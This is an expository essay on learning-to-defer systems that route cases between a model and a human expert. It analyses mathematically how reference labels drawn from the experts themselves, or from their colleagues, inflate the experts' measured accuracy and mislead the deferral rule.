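# Deferring to experts whose own labels define the ground truth

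## How a deferral system learns whom to trust

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which a system chooses, for each case, between a model's answer and a human expert's. The system is trained on past cases, each with the expert's answer and a label recording the right answer. The name goes back to *Predict Responsibly* (2017), in which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel aimed to train a model as one component of a larger decision process, with a judge or a doctor at a later stage.

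A model or a radiologist can check a chest X-ray for a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. The model can answer in minutes at any hour. The radiologist may have the patient's history to hand, but radiologists are scarce. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) puts the British shortfall at 30% and reports that an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Letting software clear the easy images would shorten that queue. British rules still require a person to sign every report, although the company Oxipit has a European safety mark for software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own.

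Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies for *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* and found that the share of images the software handled alone ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. They attributed much of the spread, and much of the risk of bias, to how each study selected its patients and determined the correct answers.

In this section, x is the case as the model sees it, here the pixels, and T is the true state, here whether there is fluid around the lung. H is the radiologist's answer and M is the model's. R is the reference label, the answer on file, and the system scores both H and M against it. Lower-case h, m and r are the accuracies of H, M and R against T, so h is the share of cases in which the radiologist is actually right. T and R differ whenever the reference label is wrong, but most of the literature uses a single letter, Y, for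 both.

The classifier turns x into M. The deferral rule, which many papers call a rejector, looks at x and either keeps M or sends the case to the radiologist. It has to decide before the radiologist has seen the case. Consulting the radiologist carries a penalty, c, measured on the same scale as an error. A hospital that sets c at 0.05 would accept one more wrong answer to save twenty consultations. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) gives a typical form for the total penalty for deferring, which adds a fixed amount to a penalty that applies if the expert's answer differs from the label.

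### Deferring is more than abstaining

Models that can decline to answer are much older than learning to defer. Mao and colleagues trace them to C. K. Chow's work from 1957 and 1970. An abstaining model incurs a fixed penalty each time it declines, so its best policy is to answer only when its confidence is at least one minus that penalty. This policy doesn't depend on who handles the declined cases or how well they do it.

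Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty for abstaining with the loss that the human would incur on that particular case. Their example is a melanoma detection model that does badly on a non-pigmented form of the cancer. An abstaining model would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer even though it is unsure. Madras and colleagues also prove that abstention and deferral are equivalent when the human's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for someone infallible.

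A hypothetical example illustrates the difference. Suppose the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, so the model hands over every case where its confidence is below 80%. On one X-ray, the model has a 70% chance of being right and the radiologist has a 60% chance. The abstaining model hands this case over, which lowers the chance of a correct reading. On another, the model has a 90% chance and the radiologist 99%, and the penalty for asking the radiologist is 0.05. The abstaining model keeps this case, although handing it over would be better because the 0.09 gain in accuracy exceeds the penalty.

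Much of what hospitals have tried so far looks closer to abstention than to deferral. Nash and colleagues describe studies that tuned a threshold until the software caught more than 99% of abnormal images, but it then correctly cleared only 28% to 67% of normal ones. A threshold like that doesn't change with the radiologist on duty.

### The ideal rule

If the system keeps the model's answer on case x, its expected loss is the chance that M is wrong. If it asks, the expected loss is the chance that H is wrong, plus c. Asking is better when

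P(H is right | x) − P(M is right | x) > c.

When c is zero, this is the rule that Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove optimal in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, except that theirs also defers when the two chances are equal. (In their paper, M stands for the expert.) When several experts are available, the comparison is with the best expert for that case, as *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) shows.

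The rule compares the radiologist with the model image by image, so a radiologist whose overall accuracy h is below the model's m can still be the right person to ask about a third of the images. The radiologist may also know things that are absent from x, such as earlier scans, and the rule then has to learn from the pixels alone which images that knowledge tends to help with. Mozannar and Sontag built this into their chest X-ray experiment by making their expert more accurate on images that showed support devices, because a patient with such a device may have a medical history the radiologist knows about.

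### The loss and its stand-in

Nobody hands the system these probabilities. It has to estimate them from training records, each holding an image x, a label R and an expert's answer H. The natural target is the number of mistakes made by whoever ends up answering. On a single record, leaving aside the cost of asking, that gives the 0-1 loss:

1{M ≠ R} if the model answers, and 1{H ≠ R} if the expert does.

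The symbol 1{…} equals one when the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise. Training a neural network directly on this count does not work in practice, because a small change to the network's parameters usually leaves the count unchanged and so does not show which way to adjust them. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss.

The surrogate of Mozannar and Sontag treats "defer" as one more label. A network for the effusion question gets three outputs: fluid, no fluid, defer. A softmax function converts the outputs into positive shares that add up to one. Write s(fluid), s(no fluid) and s(defer) for the shares; the largest one decides what the system does. On each training record the loss is

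−log s(R) − 1{H = R} · log s(defer).

The term with s(R) is the ordinary training loss of a classifier, and it shrinks as the network gives a larger share to the recorded label. The system learns whom to trust from the term with s(defer). When the radiologist's answer matches the label, the loss falls as the share for deferring grows. When the answer differs from the label, this term is zero, so a larger share for deferring does not lower the loss on that record.

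As Mozannar and Sontag note, the loss depends only on whether the expert errs, regardless of which label the expert gave. A radiologist's reading therefore enters as a single bit recording whether it matches R, which leaves out the training and hesitation behind the reading.

Over many records this bit becomes a probability. For a given x, the shares that minimise the average loss are

s(y) = P(R = y | x) / (1 + P(H = R | x)) for each label y, and

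s(defer) = P(H = R | x) / (1 + P(H = R | x)).

Suppose that images like this one are labeled "fluid" 80% of the time, and that the radiologist matches the label 90% of the time. The shares are then about 0.42 for fluid, 0.11 for no fluid and 0.47 for deferring, so the case goes to the radiologist. If the radiologist's match rate is 70% instead, the shares are 0.47, 0.12 and 0.41, and the model answers. The three shares in each case have the same denominator, so comparing the fluid and deferral shares amounts to comparing 0.8 with 0.9 or with 0.7, which is the ideal rule when deferring carries no extra penalty. Statisticians call a surrogate with this property consistent.

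The expert's agreement with the label can also affect how the classifier is trained. Mozannar and Sontag add an optional weight that reduces the ordinary training loss on records where H equals R, so training concentrates on cases the expert gets wrong. They tested this on synthetic data with models too simple for the whole task. Setting the weight to zero raised the system's accuracy by an average of 6.39 percentage points over a baseline that fitted the classifier and a model of the expert separately, then compared their confidence.

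The method can also work with human answers. In another experiment, the expert simulated an average crowdworker, with answers drawn from about fifty people's labels for each small photograph. This expert was right 95.22% of the time, and the combined system reached 96.29%. The crowdworkers did not help make R, because the photographs came from CIFAR-10, a dataset published with its labels in 2009, a decade before the crowdworkers labeled them.

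### Someone else supplies the truth

The ideal rule is stated in terms of being right, which ought to mean matching the true label T, but the 0-1 loss and the surrogate use only the recorded label R. The classifier's confidence estimates P(R = y | x), the expert's reliability estimates P(H = R | x), and the final test of the system also counts matches with R. Unless R equals T in every case, the system has learned who tends to match the recorded label rather than who tends to be right.

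The papers explicitly assume that true labels are available, but don't discuss the assumption further. Madras and colleagues posit "ground truth labels". *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that may incur a penalty for getting extra information about a case, but every training record comes with its label. This is a reasonable way to isolate a mathematical problem, but it relies on somebody outside the system to supply the true labels.

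The formulation has barely changed since 2020. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, November 2026) starts from the same 0-1 loss, rule and softmax surrogate, and describes the label as "the true label". It adds change over time, with an expert who tires over a working week and a deferral rule that adapts. The paper also notes, correctly, that the optimal rule doesn't require the expert's answer and the label to be independent. The theorem therefore holds even if one person wrote both, and this can't be detected from the mathematics.

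Their chest X-ray experiment shows how the assumption works in practice. Tracking the expert's drift raised the system's area under the ROC curve from 0.792 to 0.837, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the radiologist was a short program that returned the recorded label with a set probability and a wrong answer otherwise. Mozannar and Sontag had built their chest X-ray expert in a similar way. Simulating an expert from R can show whether an algorithm finds the cases where H and R agree, but not what happens when R is wrong, because the simulation treats R as correct.

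Even the realistic details come from comparing radiologists with other radiologists. Mou and colleagues took the pattern of fatigue from a 2021 study by Vosshenrich and colleagues, which compared trainees' preliminary reports with the final versions that senior staff had reviewed. They took the range of accuracy from three radiologists whom the X-ray dataset's creators had scored against the majority vote of five others, then exaggerated the swings to make the test harder.

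That dataset is CheXpert, and both papers rely on it. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, labelled by a program that searches the text of the radiologists' reports for 14 kinds of finding. Each training label is therefore a program's reading of one radiologist's written opinion. The labels for the 500 test cases come from a vote of the five radiologists.

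Mozannar and Sontag write that their gold standard is what expert radiologists predict from the X-ray alone. They conclude that the image contains everything needed to work out the label, so a powerful enough model with enough data would match it perfectly and never need to defer. To create a need for deferral, they ran a further experiment with the left part of every X-ray hidden. Their reasoning is sound for R, but applied to whether there is fluid around a lung, it would mean that a model that had learned to reproduce the radiologists' readings, mistakes included, had nothing more to gain from a better-informed doctor.

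*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) closes the gap by assumption. It obtains every label from expert review and assumes that the experts "always provide the correct answer". A hospital that builds a deferral system from its own archive has no guarantee that its labels are correct. The radiologist who will receive the deferred X-rays may have written the reports that supplied R, or may have trained alongside the people who did. What does the deferral rule learn when the labels come from the expert or the expert's colleagues?

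## Is there a fact for the expert to be wrong about?

A radiologist can be marked wrong for a correct reading when colleagues wrote the labels, but only if what makes a reading correct is something other than the colleagues' opinion. The colleagues may have misread the image when R is a proxy for fluid around a lung, but it is less obvious what the members of an online forum could have got wrong when R records whether they find a comment offensive.

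Some labels report a fact that experts try to detect. For example, a patient either has invasive breast cancer or does not. This true state, T, exists before anyone looks at the slide and stays the same if the pathologist revises the diagnosis.

Other labels depend on a standard set by a group's own judgements. What counts as offensive in a community depends on what its members take offence at, so T, if there is one, is a fact about the members.

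Some labels also name findings that the image itself defines. Apical periodontitis, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, can show up on a dental X-ray as a dark area where bone has been lost. A more careful look at the same X-ray can settle whether the dark area is there, but whether the tooth is diseased depends on the tissue. A dentist could therefore mark every dark area correctly and still miss most of the disease. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) cites a study of human cadavers in which readers of a single digital X-ray caught only 27% of the lesions that tissue sections confirmed.

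### Why agreement is not accuracy

The argument against treating agreement with R as accuracy has four premises:

1. The case has a true state, T, that does not depend on what anyone judges.
2. R is somebody's judgement of T, and the evidence for it sometimes misleads.
3. R therefore differs from T on some cases.
4. The score counts how often the expert's answer, H, matches R.

The score can therefore rise when the expert repeats the mistakes in R and fall when the expert avoids them. Suppose the labels are wrong on 10 of 100 X-rays. A radiologist who reads all 100 correctly scores 90%, while one who makes the same ten mistakes as the labellers scores 100%, with a true accuracy of 90%.

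Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because when two people give different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Alkhattab and Bokhary report that two specialists who read 1,717 dental X-rays disagreed on 22% of teeth. If each tooth has one right answer, their error rates must add up to at least 22%, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 89%. Had they agreed on every tooth, their accuracy could still have been anywhere from zero to 100%.

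A defender of agreement as a measure can reject the first premise by arguing that, for some targets, no T exists independently of people's judgements, so there is nothing for agreement to fall short of. This argument is clearly wrong about cancer but looks plausible for offensiveness, so the defender needs a test for telling such cases apart.

### Tracking a fact or settling it

The philosopher Crispin Wright proposed one. *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, Ali Hossein Khani's article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introduces it through Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all and only pious actions. They disagree about whether the gods love an action because it is pious or it is pious because the gods love it.

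Wright puts the same question to any quality F, starting from a statement that both sides can accept:

If the conditions for judging are good, then x is F if and only if a suitable judge judges that x is F.

An expert's judgement might track a fact that was already settled, or it might determine the fact, so that x is F because suitable judges would judge it to be F. Both readings predict that the judgement and the fact will match, so no amount of agreement data can show which is correct.

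Wright instead looks at the concept, and requires that anyone who grasps it can see without research that the statement is true if judgements are to determine whether something is F. The good conditions must be specific, since "whatever it takes to get the answer right" would make the statement trivially true. They also must not presuppose which things are F. Finally, there must be no better explanation for why all this holds. Wright thinks colour meets these requirements, because good light, normal eyesight and attention make someone a good judge of redness, and none of these assumes that the object is red. He thinks shape does not, because if a surface looks square but measuring it shows otherwise, we go by the measurement, and only experience teaches us that careful looking and measuring tend to agree.

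Whether a patient has invasive cancer or fluid around a lung is, like an object's shape, a fact that doesn't depend on the expert's impression. The impression can be checked against other evidence, such as what a needle draws out of the chest.

Offensiveness is less like colour than it seems. Wright considers the judgement that a remark by Jones was "culpably insensitive". A good judge of the remark needs to know the context and Jones's motives, but also needs sound moral sense, and nobody can say who has that without already taking a view on similar moral questions. The conditions for judging well therefore presuppose some of what the judgements were meant to settle. Wright thinks moral qualities fit neither the model of colour nor that of shape.

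Whoever designs the labels therefore has to choose which question to ask. A survey could answer "Would most members of this forum take offence?", and only members' answers would count. Hiring people to answer "Is it wrong to post this?" does not turn it into a question that a survey could settle.

Even where judgement determines the answer, some judgements don't count. Someone who is colour-blind or looking in bad light can be wrong about whether something is red. Similarly, an annotator who misses a piece of slang can be wrong about what the forum finds offensive.

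### The scorer can be wrong

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a related point in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he answered the slogan that the law is whatever the courts say it is. Hart compares a supreme court to the official scorer in a game. Before the game has a scorer, the players apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree. Then a scorer arrives whose rulings are final. If the scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but the ruling is still a mistake because the scorer's job is to apply the same rule the players used.

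Hart contrasts this with an imaginary game, "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. That scorer could never be wrong, because there would be no correct score independent of the scorer's choice.

A reference label is final in the same way as a scorer's ruling. Once R is in the test set, it counts against everyone who answered differently, but that is no reason to think it infallible. Hart says that a player who calls out the score in scorer's discretion can only predict what the scorer will say, whereas a player in an ordinary game is unofficially applying the same rule as the scorer. He thinks it would be absurd to describe an overruled player in an ordinary game as someone whose prediction failed. Mozannar and Sontag's loss function treats a radiologist who disagrees with R as just such a failed predictor, because it keeps only whether the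 reading matched R.

Hart's account also covers standards that exist only because people hold to them. A legal system's rules for its judges would disappear if most judges stopped following them, but no single judge sets them, so the others can point out when one judge departs from them. Likewise, if a forum moderator deletes every comment containing the word "idiot" when nobody else on the forum minds it, those rulings are final but wrong by the forum's standard. If most moderators did the same and the members came to accept it, the standard would change.

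So it makes sense to score one member against the group even when there is no fact beyond the group's judgement. Scoring a member against R makes much less sense when R comes from that same member, because comparing a moderator's answers with their own earlier labels measures consistency, and the moderator with the odd view about "idiot" may be perfectly consistent.

Rules are also unclear in some cases, where the scorer has to make a choice. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, points out that Hart accepted this but denied that it turns judging into scorer's discretion, although Shiner thinks Hart's metaphors left him open to attack. The settled core of the rules may be smaller than Hart's example suggests. *Calling Balls and Strikes* (2026), an article by a Harvard law professor, argues that baseball umpires rely on shared practices and unwritten principles as well as clear-cut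 rules. This makes it harder to prove a particular call wrong, although an umpire can depart from a shared practice as well as from a clear-cut rule.

### Hard cases: biopsies and research proposals

When an image leaves doubt about cancer, doctors usually order a biopsy. A biopsy also has to be interpreted by a person, a pathologist who looks at stained tissue and decides what to call it.

Joann Elmore and colleagues measured how well such readings agree in a 2015 study of breast biopsies. According to the evidence review *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, the study covered 240 lesions and 115 pathologists, plus three experts who supplied the reference diagnosis. The possible diagnoses were benign, atypia (benign, but with abnormal-looking cells), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) and invasive cancer. Overall agreement was 75.3%. The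 pathologist Andrew Beck, who picked the study as a paper of the year for *Progress in Medicine* (2015), reports 96% agreement for invasive cancer and 48% for atypia. When the reference diagnosis was atypia, the pathologists called it DCIS 17.1% of the time.

These figures themselves measure agreement with R. In *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures*, a later study from the same line of research, three experienced pathologists read 240 slides independently and then reached a consensus over several meetings and webinars.

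None of this makes cancer a matter of opinion. We would expect the 96% agreement if invasive cancer is a fact that pathologists detect well, although a mistake they all shared would not show up in that figure. Atypia depends both on the cells themselves and on where pathologists drew the line between atypical and ordinary ones, which they did partly to predict who will develop cancer. One pathologist can misapply the line. The line may also be in the wrong place for predicting cancer, and then the whole profession can apply it consistently and still predict badly.

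Later events may not settle which has happened. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, published in December 2024, 13 specialists from the United Kingdom and Ireland re-read ten breast biopsies on which local groups had failed to agree. For all ten patients, the tissue that doctors later removed with a vacuum-assisted needle was benign, with no remaining atypia, and the next annual mammogram was normal. These results are good evidence that the patients did not have cancer, but they don't show whether the cells in the original samples were atypical.

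The amount of disagreement also depends on which cases the readers see. The evidence review on DCIS describes an analysis by Segnan and colleagues of 27 studies and 13,017 lesions. In six studies with consecutive, random or stratified samples, readers misclassified at most 3.2% of benign lesions as DCIS. In five studies of cases selected for a second opinion, the figure was as high as 34.48%. A deferral system also selects cases for a second opinion, so a pathologist's agreement rate on ordinary cases may not hold for deferred cases.

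The question is even harder to answer for research proposals. Suppose a funder of AI safety research has senior researchers rank proposals, trains a model on the rankings, and sends the close calls back to one of the researchers. A high rank might mean that the project would produce useful results, which is a fact, but nobody will observe it if the funder turns the proposal down. It might instead mean that the field considers the proposal good work. The field sets that standard, and a single referee can depart from it. Or it might mean that the proposal meets a written checklist, for instance by including a control condition, which anyone can verify by rereading the proposal.

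A researcher who ranks an unfashionable proposal first is wrong by the field's standard but may be right about which proposal will produce the best results. The funder presumably wants results, so the rankings are best treated as forecasts that could turn out wrong. If the funder scores the model and the referee only by how well they match other researchers' rankings, both will score higher the more they share the field's tastes.

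### Keeping the disagreement

Merging several people's answers into one label hides how much they disagreed. Barbara Plank, a computational linguist, argued in a 2022 paper that people who build datasets are too quick to treat disagreement as noise. She prefers the term "human label variation", because people often differ for good reasons, such as an ambiguous sentence or a real difference of opinion. She wants researchers to account for that variation when they collect data, train models and evaluate them.

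Her case is strongest where people's judgements set the standard. If 60% of a forum's members find a comment offensive, the single label "offensive" discards the views of the other 40%. Suppose R is the answer of one randomly chosen member. Someone who always gives the majority answer will match R on 60% of such comments, and no one can do better without knowing which member was chosen. The mismatches are not errors, so it would be better to compare people's answers with the whole distribution, or to use a scoring rule designed for such questions.

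When there is a fact to be wrong about, a split means that some of the experts are wrong, as when six of ten pathologists see invasive cancer and four do not. The split is still worth recording because it marks a difficult case. But the probability of cancer is not necessarily 60%, since all ten may have learned to overlook the same feature.

Keeping every answer also means keeping those that are just slips. In 2024 Weber-Genzel, Peng, de Marneffe and Plank tried to separate slips from legitimate variation in labels for whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators explained each label they gave, and in a second round they judged whether the explanations, including their own, made sense. An annotator who rejects their own earlier reasoning has good grounds to call the label a mistake, even if the question has more than one acceptable answer. The method won't catch mistakes that annotators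 still believe in, which matter most for cancer.

### Labels in a working hospital

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, saw different kinds of target being confused in practice. They spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital, where 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, were deciding whether to adopt AI tools. The hospital tested five tools with impressive published scores, and none met expectations.

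The managers first checked who had written the developers' labels and how experienced those people were. They didn't ask what the labels measured until after the disappointing trials. One manager asked, "The standard we use is the radiologists' read, but is the radiologist right?"

For some tools, the problem was the standard for a correct answer. One tool estimated the age of a child's bones from a hand X-ray, and its developers reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.989. Radiologists do this task by finding the closest match in an atlas of images, but hospitals use different atlases and methods. The managers wondered whether the tool had learned a different standard from theirs, in which case it could have been right by the developers' standard and wrong by the hospital's. Another tool sorted chest X-rays by urgency. The managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal"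 to "normal", which altered how many cases went to the front of the queue. They made this change because they had changed their minds about what the hospital should read first, without having learned anything new about hearts.

For the two breast cancer tools, there was a fact to be right or wrong about. One developer took its labels from biopsies, and the other from biopsies or a doctor's diagnosis a year later. The hospital's trials relied mostly on a single radiologist's reading. When a tool and that radiologist disagreed, the managers often couldn't tell from the trial which was wrong, and they left the future of both tools undecided. The hospital tested the tools against worse labels than the developers used, so the poor results are weaker evidence against the tools than they look.

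Lebovitz and colleagues argue more broadly that labels record experts' conclusions but not the working habits behind them. In the study behind the mammogram tool, for example, the human readers worked without patients' earlier images, to keep the comparison with the software fair. Radiologists at the hospital considered those images essential. A deferral system that learned from such readings would underestimate how well a radiologist performs with the patient's full file.

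### Why CLAIM dropped "ground truth"

Calling R the "ground truth" makes these differences easy to miss. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, an update of a widely used reporting guideline, tell researchers to write "reference standard" instead. They consulted a panel of 72 people, including doctors, AI scientists, journal editors and statisticians. "Ground truth" comes from meteorology, where it means what someone on the ground observed directly rather than what an instrument sensed from a distance. In medicine, the phrase suggests that someone knows the absolute truth, but the label is often uncertain. They also reject "gold standard", because many economies have given theirs up and because the phrase can mean different things. "Reference standard" was already the usual term in research on diagnostic tests.

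The new term is less misleading, but a study can adopt it and still report "accuracy" against one radiologist's opinion. Mermel (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, had already proposed reserving "reference standard" for a widely accepted gold standard or a proxy that correlates highly with the clinical outcome. He says researchers who have neither should report agreement with a comparison method instead of accuracy, sensitivity or specificity. For offensive comments, nothing would be lost, because the label is meant to capture agreement with the community. For cancer, readers would learn that nobody has yet checked the answers against the disease.

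Tejani and colleagues also ask researchers to explain why they chose their reference standard, describe its possible errors and biases, and report how many people wrote the labels, their qualifications, and how much their labels varied. They do not specifically ask whether those people are also the experts whose performance the study measures.

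## How an expert's own labels enter the score

We can calculate how much the score shifts when the experts being tested, or their colleagues, also write the labels. The calculation is short and requires each judge's accuracy, the labels' accuracy, and how often a judge and the labels are wrong on the same cases.

### The agreement formula

Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as fluid or no fluid. A judge, human or machine, is right with probability a, and the reference label R is right with probability r. The judge's score is the share of cases in which the judge's answer matches R. They match when both are right or both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer.

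If the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the mistakes in R, both are right with probability a·r and both are wrong with probability (1−a)(1−r). If the mistakes tend to fall on the same cases, both are wrong more often than that. The excess is the covariance of the two errors:

Cov = P(judge and R both wrong) − (1−a)(1−r).

The chance that both are right equals one, minus the two error rates, plus the chance that both are wrong. It therefore rises by the same excess, and the judge's score is

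P(judge = R) = a·r + (1−a)(1−r) + 2·Cov.

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* gives a worked example that can be used to check the part of the formula without the covariance. Of 1,000 cases, 100 are truly positive. A classifier is right on 80% of cases of either kind, the labels are right on 90%, and their errors are independent. Counting the cases one group at a time gives 740 matches between the classifier and the labels, which agrees with the formula's 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The label errors lower measured sensitivity, the share of positive cases that the classifier catches, much more. Sensitivity appears to be 50% instead of 80%, because half of the 180 cases labeled positive are really negative.

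Writing the formula once for the expert and once for the model, then subtracting, gives the measured gap:

measured gap = (2r−1)(h−m) + 2[Cov(H's error, R's error) − Cov(M's error, R's error)].

The true gap, h−m, is multiplied here by 2r−1. This factor is 1 when the labels are perfect, 0.8 when they are right 90% of the time, and 0 when they are coin flips. Label errors that are unrelated to either judge's errors therefore shrink the better judge's measured lead, but they don't change who is ahead as long as the labels are right more than half the time.

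The term in square brackets is the covariance between the expert's mistakes and the label's, minus the covariance between the model's mistakes and the label's. Each percentage point of covariance adds two points to a score, one from mistakes that also appear in the label and one from correct answers that the label would otherwise have contradicted.

*The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) derives a similar split for sensitivity and specificity, the share of negative cases that a test labels negative. One term comes from the imperfect reference and almost always lowers the estimate. The other comes from dependence between the errors and can raise or lower it.

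They calculate the covariance separately for people with and without the disease, whereas the formula above pools everyone. The pooled covariance can be positive even when two readers have no influence on each other. Suppose 20% of patients are ill, and each of two readers correctly identifies 60% of ill patients and 95% of healthy ones. Their mistakes are concentrated among the ill patients, which raises their agreement by about four percentage points. Cases that are hard for everyone have the same effect.

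Because the formula contains only the difference between the two covariances, errors that the expert and the model share equally with R cancel out. Simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (Menten and Lesaffre, 2015) are consistent with this. When two tests were compared against an imperfect reference, the estimated difference in sensitivity and specificity was badly wrong only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. A radiologist and software, both scored against other radiologists' readings, could easily be such a pair.

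### One expert and one model against four sets of labels

Suppose an expert has an accuracy of 0.80 and a model has an accuracy of 0.85, and the model's errors are independent of every expert's. The true gap, expert minus model, is −0.05. The hospital can get its labels in four ways.

(a) R is the expert's own label. The expert scores 1.00, and would do so even if the labels were random. The model scores 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71, and most of its lost points are for correct answers on cases the expert got wrong. H's error and R's error are the same event, so their covariance is 0.20 − 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.16, which raises the expert's score from 0.68 to 1.00. In Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss, deferral gets a share of one half when the expert always matches the label. No label's share can be larger, so the trained network defers on every image unless it can predict the expert's answer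 with certainty.

(b) R is the majority vote of three independent experts, including this one, each with an accuracy of 0.80. The majority is right when all three are right (0.512) or exactly two are (0.384), so r is 0.896. The expert differs from the majority only when both colleagues disagree with them, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, so the expert scores 0.84. The model scores 0.85 × 0.896 + 0.15 × 0.104 = 0.777, so the expert still scores higher than the model despite being less accurate.

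(c) R is the majority vote of three other independent experts. The labels are exactly as accurate as before, but this expert no longer has a vote and scores 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 0.738. The model still scores 0.777, so the two are now ranked correctly. The measured gap of −0.040 is the true gap multiplied by 2r − 1 = 0.792.

(d) R again comes from three other experts, but all experts share a blind spot, a tenth of cases on which every one of them gives the wrong answer. On the rest, each expert is independently right 8 times in 9, which keeps individual accuracy at 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.80. Outside the blind spot the majority is right with probability 704/729, or 0.966, so r is 0.869. The expert matches R on every case in the blind spot and on 86.2% of the others, for a score of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.862 = 0.876. The model, which is right 85% of the time on both kinds of case, scores 0.85 × 0.869 +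 0.15 × 0.131 = 0.758.

| Source of R | Accuracy of R | Expert's score | Model's score | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The expert alone | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.710 | +0.290 |
| (b) Three experts, including this one | 0.896 | 0.840 | 0.777 | +0.063 |
| (c) Three other experts, independent errors | 0.896 | 0.738 | 0.777 | −0.040 |
| (d) Three other experts, common blind spot | 0.869 | 0.876 | 0.758 | +0.118 |

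The expert's false lead is almost twice as large with the blind spot as with a vote on the panel, even though the expert did not help write the labels in the blind-spot case.

### Deferring into the blind spot

A deferral rule compares the expert with the model case by case, so it matters which cases have these errors. Suppose the system can recognise the blind-spot cases from the image, perhaps because the fluid lies in an unusual place, and consulting the expert carries a penalty of 0.05.

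On the blind-spot cases, which the experts always get wrong, the expert matches R every time and the model 15% of the time, so the system defers. On the other cases, the expert matches R 86.2% of the time and the model 82.6%. That difference is smaller than the penalty, so the model answers.

Deferral raises the system's accuracy from 0.758 to 0.843 when measured against R, but lowers its true accuracy from 0.85 to 0.765. With this penalty for asking the expert, the best policy would have been never to ask. Without the penalty, the system would defer every case and be right 80% of the time, when it could have reached 88.5% by deferring all but the blind-spot cases, which it would leave to the model.

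The formula also works within each group of cases. In the blind spot, r is zero, so the factor 2r−1 is −1, and the model's true lead of 85 points appears as a deficit of 85. Testing on fresh cases wouldn't reveal the problem if the same kind of panel labels them. A bigger test set wouldn't reveal it either, because more cases make the estimate more precise without moving it towards the truth.

### The ceiling on a perfect model

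A perfect model has no errors to share with anyone, so its score is r. In the blind-spot example, r is 0.869, so a perfect model would score lower than the expert, who scores 0.876 despite being wrong on a fifth of all cases.

An expert outscores a perfect model whenever R is also wrong on more than half of the expert's mistakes. In the example, the expert errs on 20% of all cases, made up of 10.3% where R is also wrong and 9.7% where R is right.

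The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates diagnostic tests, warns companies in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that when a new test disagrees with the comparison method, the new test isn't necessarily wrong. Like Mermel, the agency wants companies to report agreement instead of sensitivity and specificity if the comparison method isn't a reference standard.

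### Identity, inclusion and shared errors

The expert's answers can enter the score by identity, when R is the expert's own label, or by inclusion, when the expert is one of several people whose labels are used to produce R. They can also match R through shared errors, when the expert and the labellers separately make the same mistakes.

Identity is an extreme form of inclusion. If panel members err independently, the covariance that comes from having a vote is

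h(1−h) × P(the expert's vote decides the outcome).

An expert who writes the label alone always decides it, which gives 0.16. On a panel of three, the expert decides when the other two split, which happens 32% of the time, and the expert's own vote adds about 10 points to their score. On a panel of seven, the other six split evenly only 8% of the time, and the expert's vote adds 2.6 points. A bigger panel therefore reduces the effect of including the expert's vote, but it doesn't correct a blind spot. If the panel in (d) had hundreds of members, the expert would score 0.90 and the model 0.78.

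Medical statisticians use the term incorporation bias for both identity and inclusion. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* illustrates inclusion with a hypothetical study of whether a hand X-ray can predict which broken fingers will need surgery. Surgeons look at the X-ray when deciding whether to operate, so it helps determine the outcome it is supposed to predict. The article also reports something close to identity in three real studies of how police officers detect drug impairment. In all three, the field sobriety test was both the test under evaluation and the standard for judging it.

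Inclusion can be hard to spot. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that it often happens when the reference standard is a clinician's judgement, because the clinician has usually seen the test result. It also describes a related problem in which the person interpreting the reference test knows the first test's result and searches harder for disease if it was positive. A radiologist who can see a colleague's report while labelling an X-ray may be doing the same.

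Discrepant analysis also uses the result being tested to help set the label. Researchers compare a new test with an imperfect reference, accept the result when the two agree, and use a further test only when they disagree. When there are two possible answers, the label is the same as the majority result of all three tests, including the new one. Subtil and colleagues expected the method to be preferable in some situations, though they note that critics consider it unscientific.

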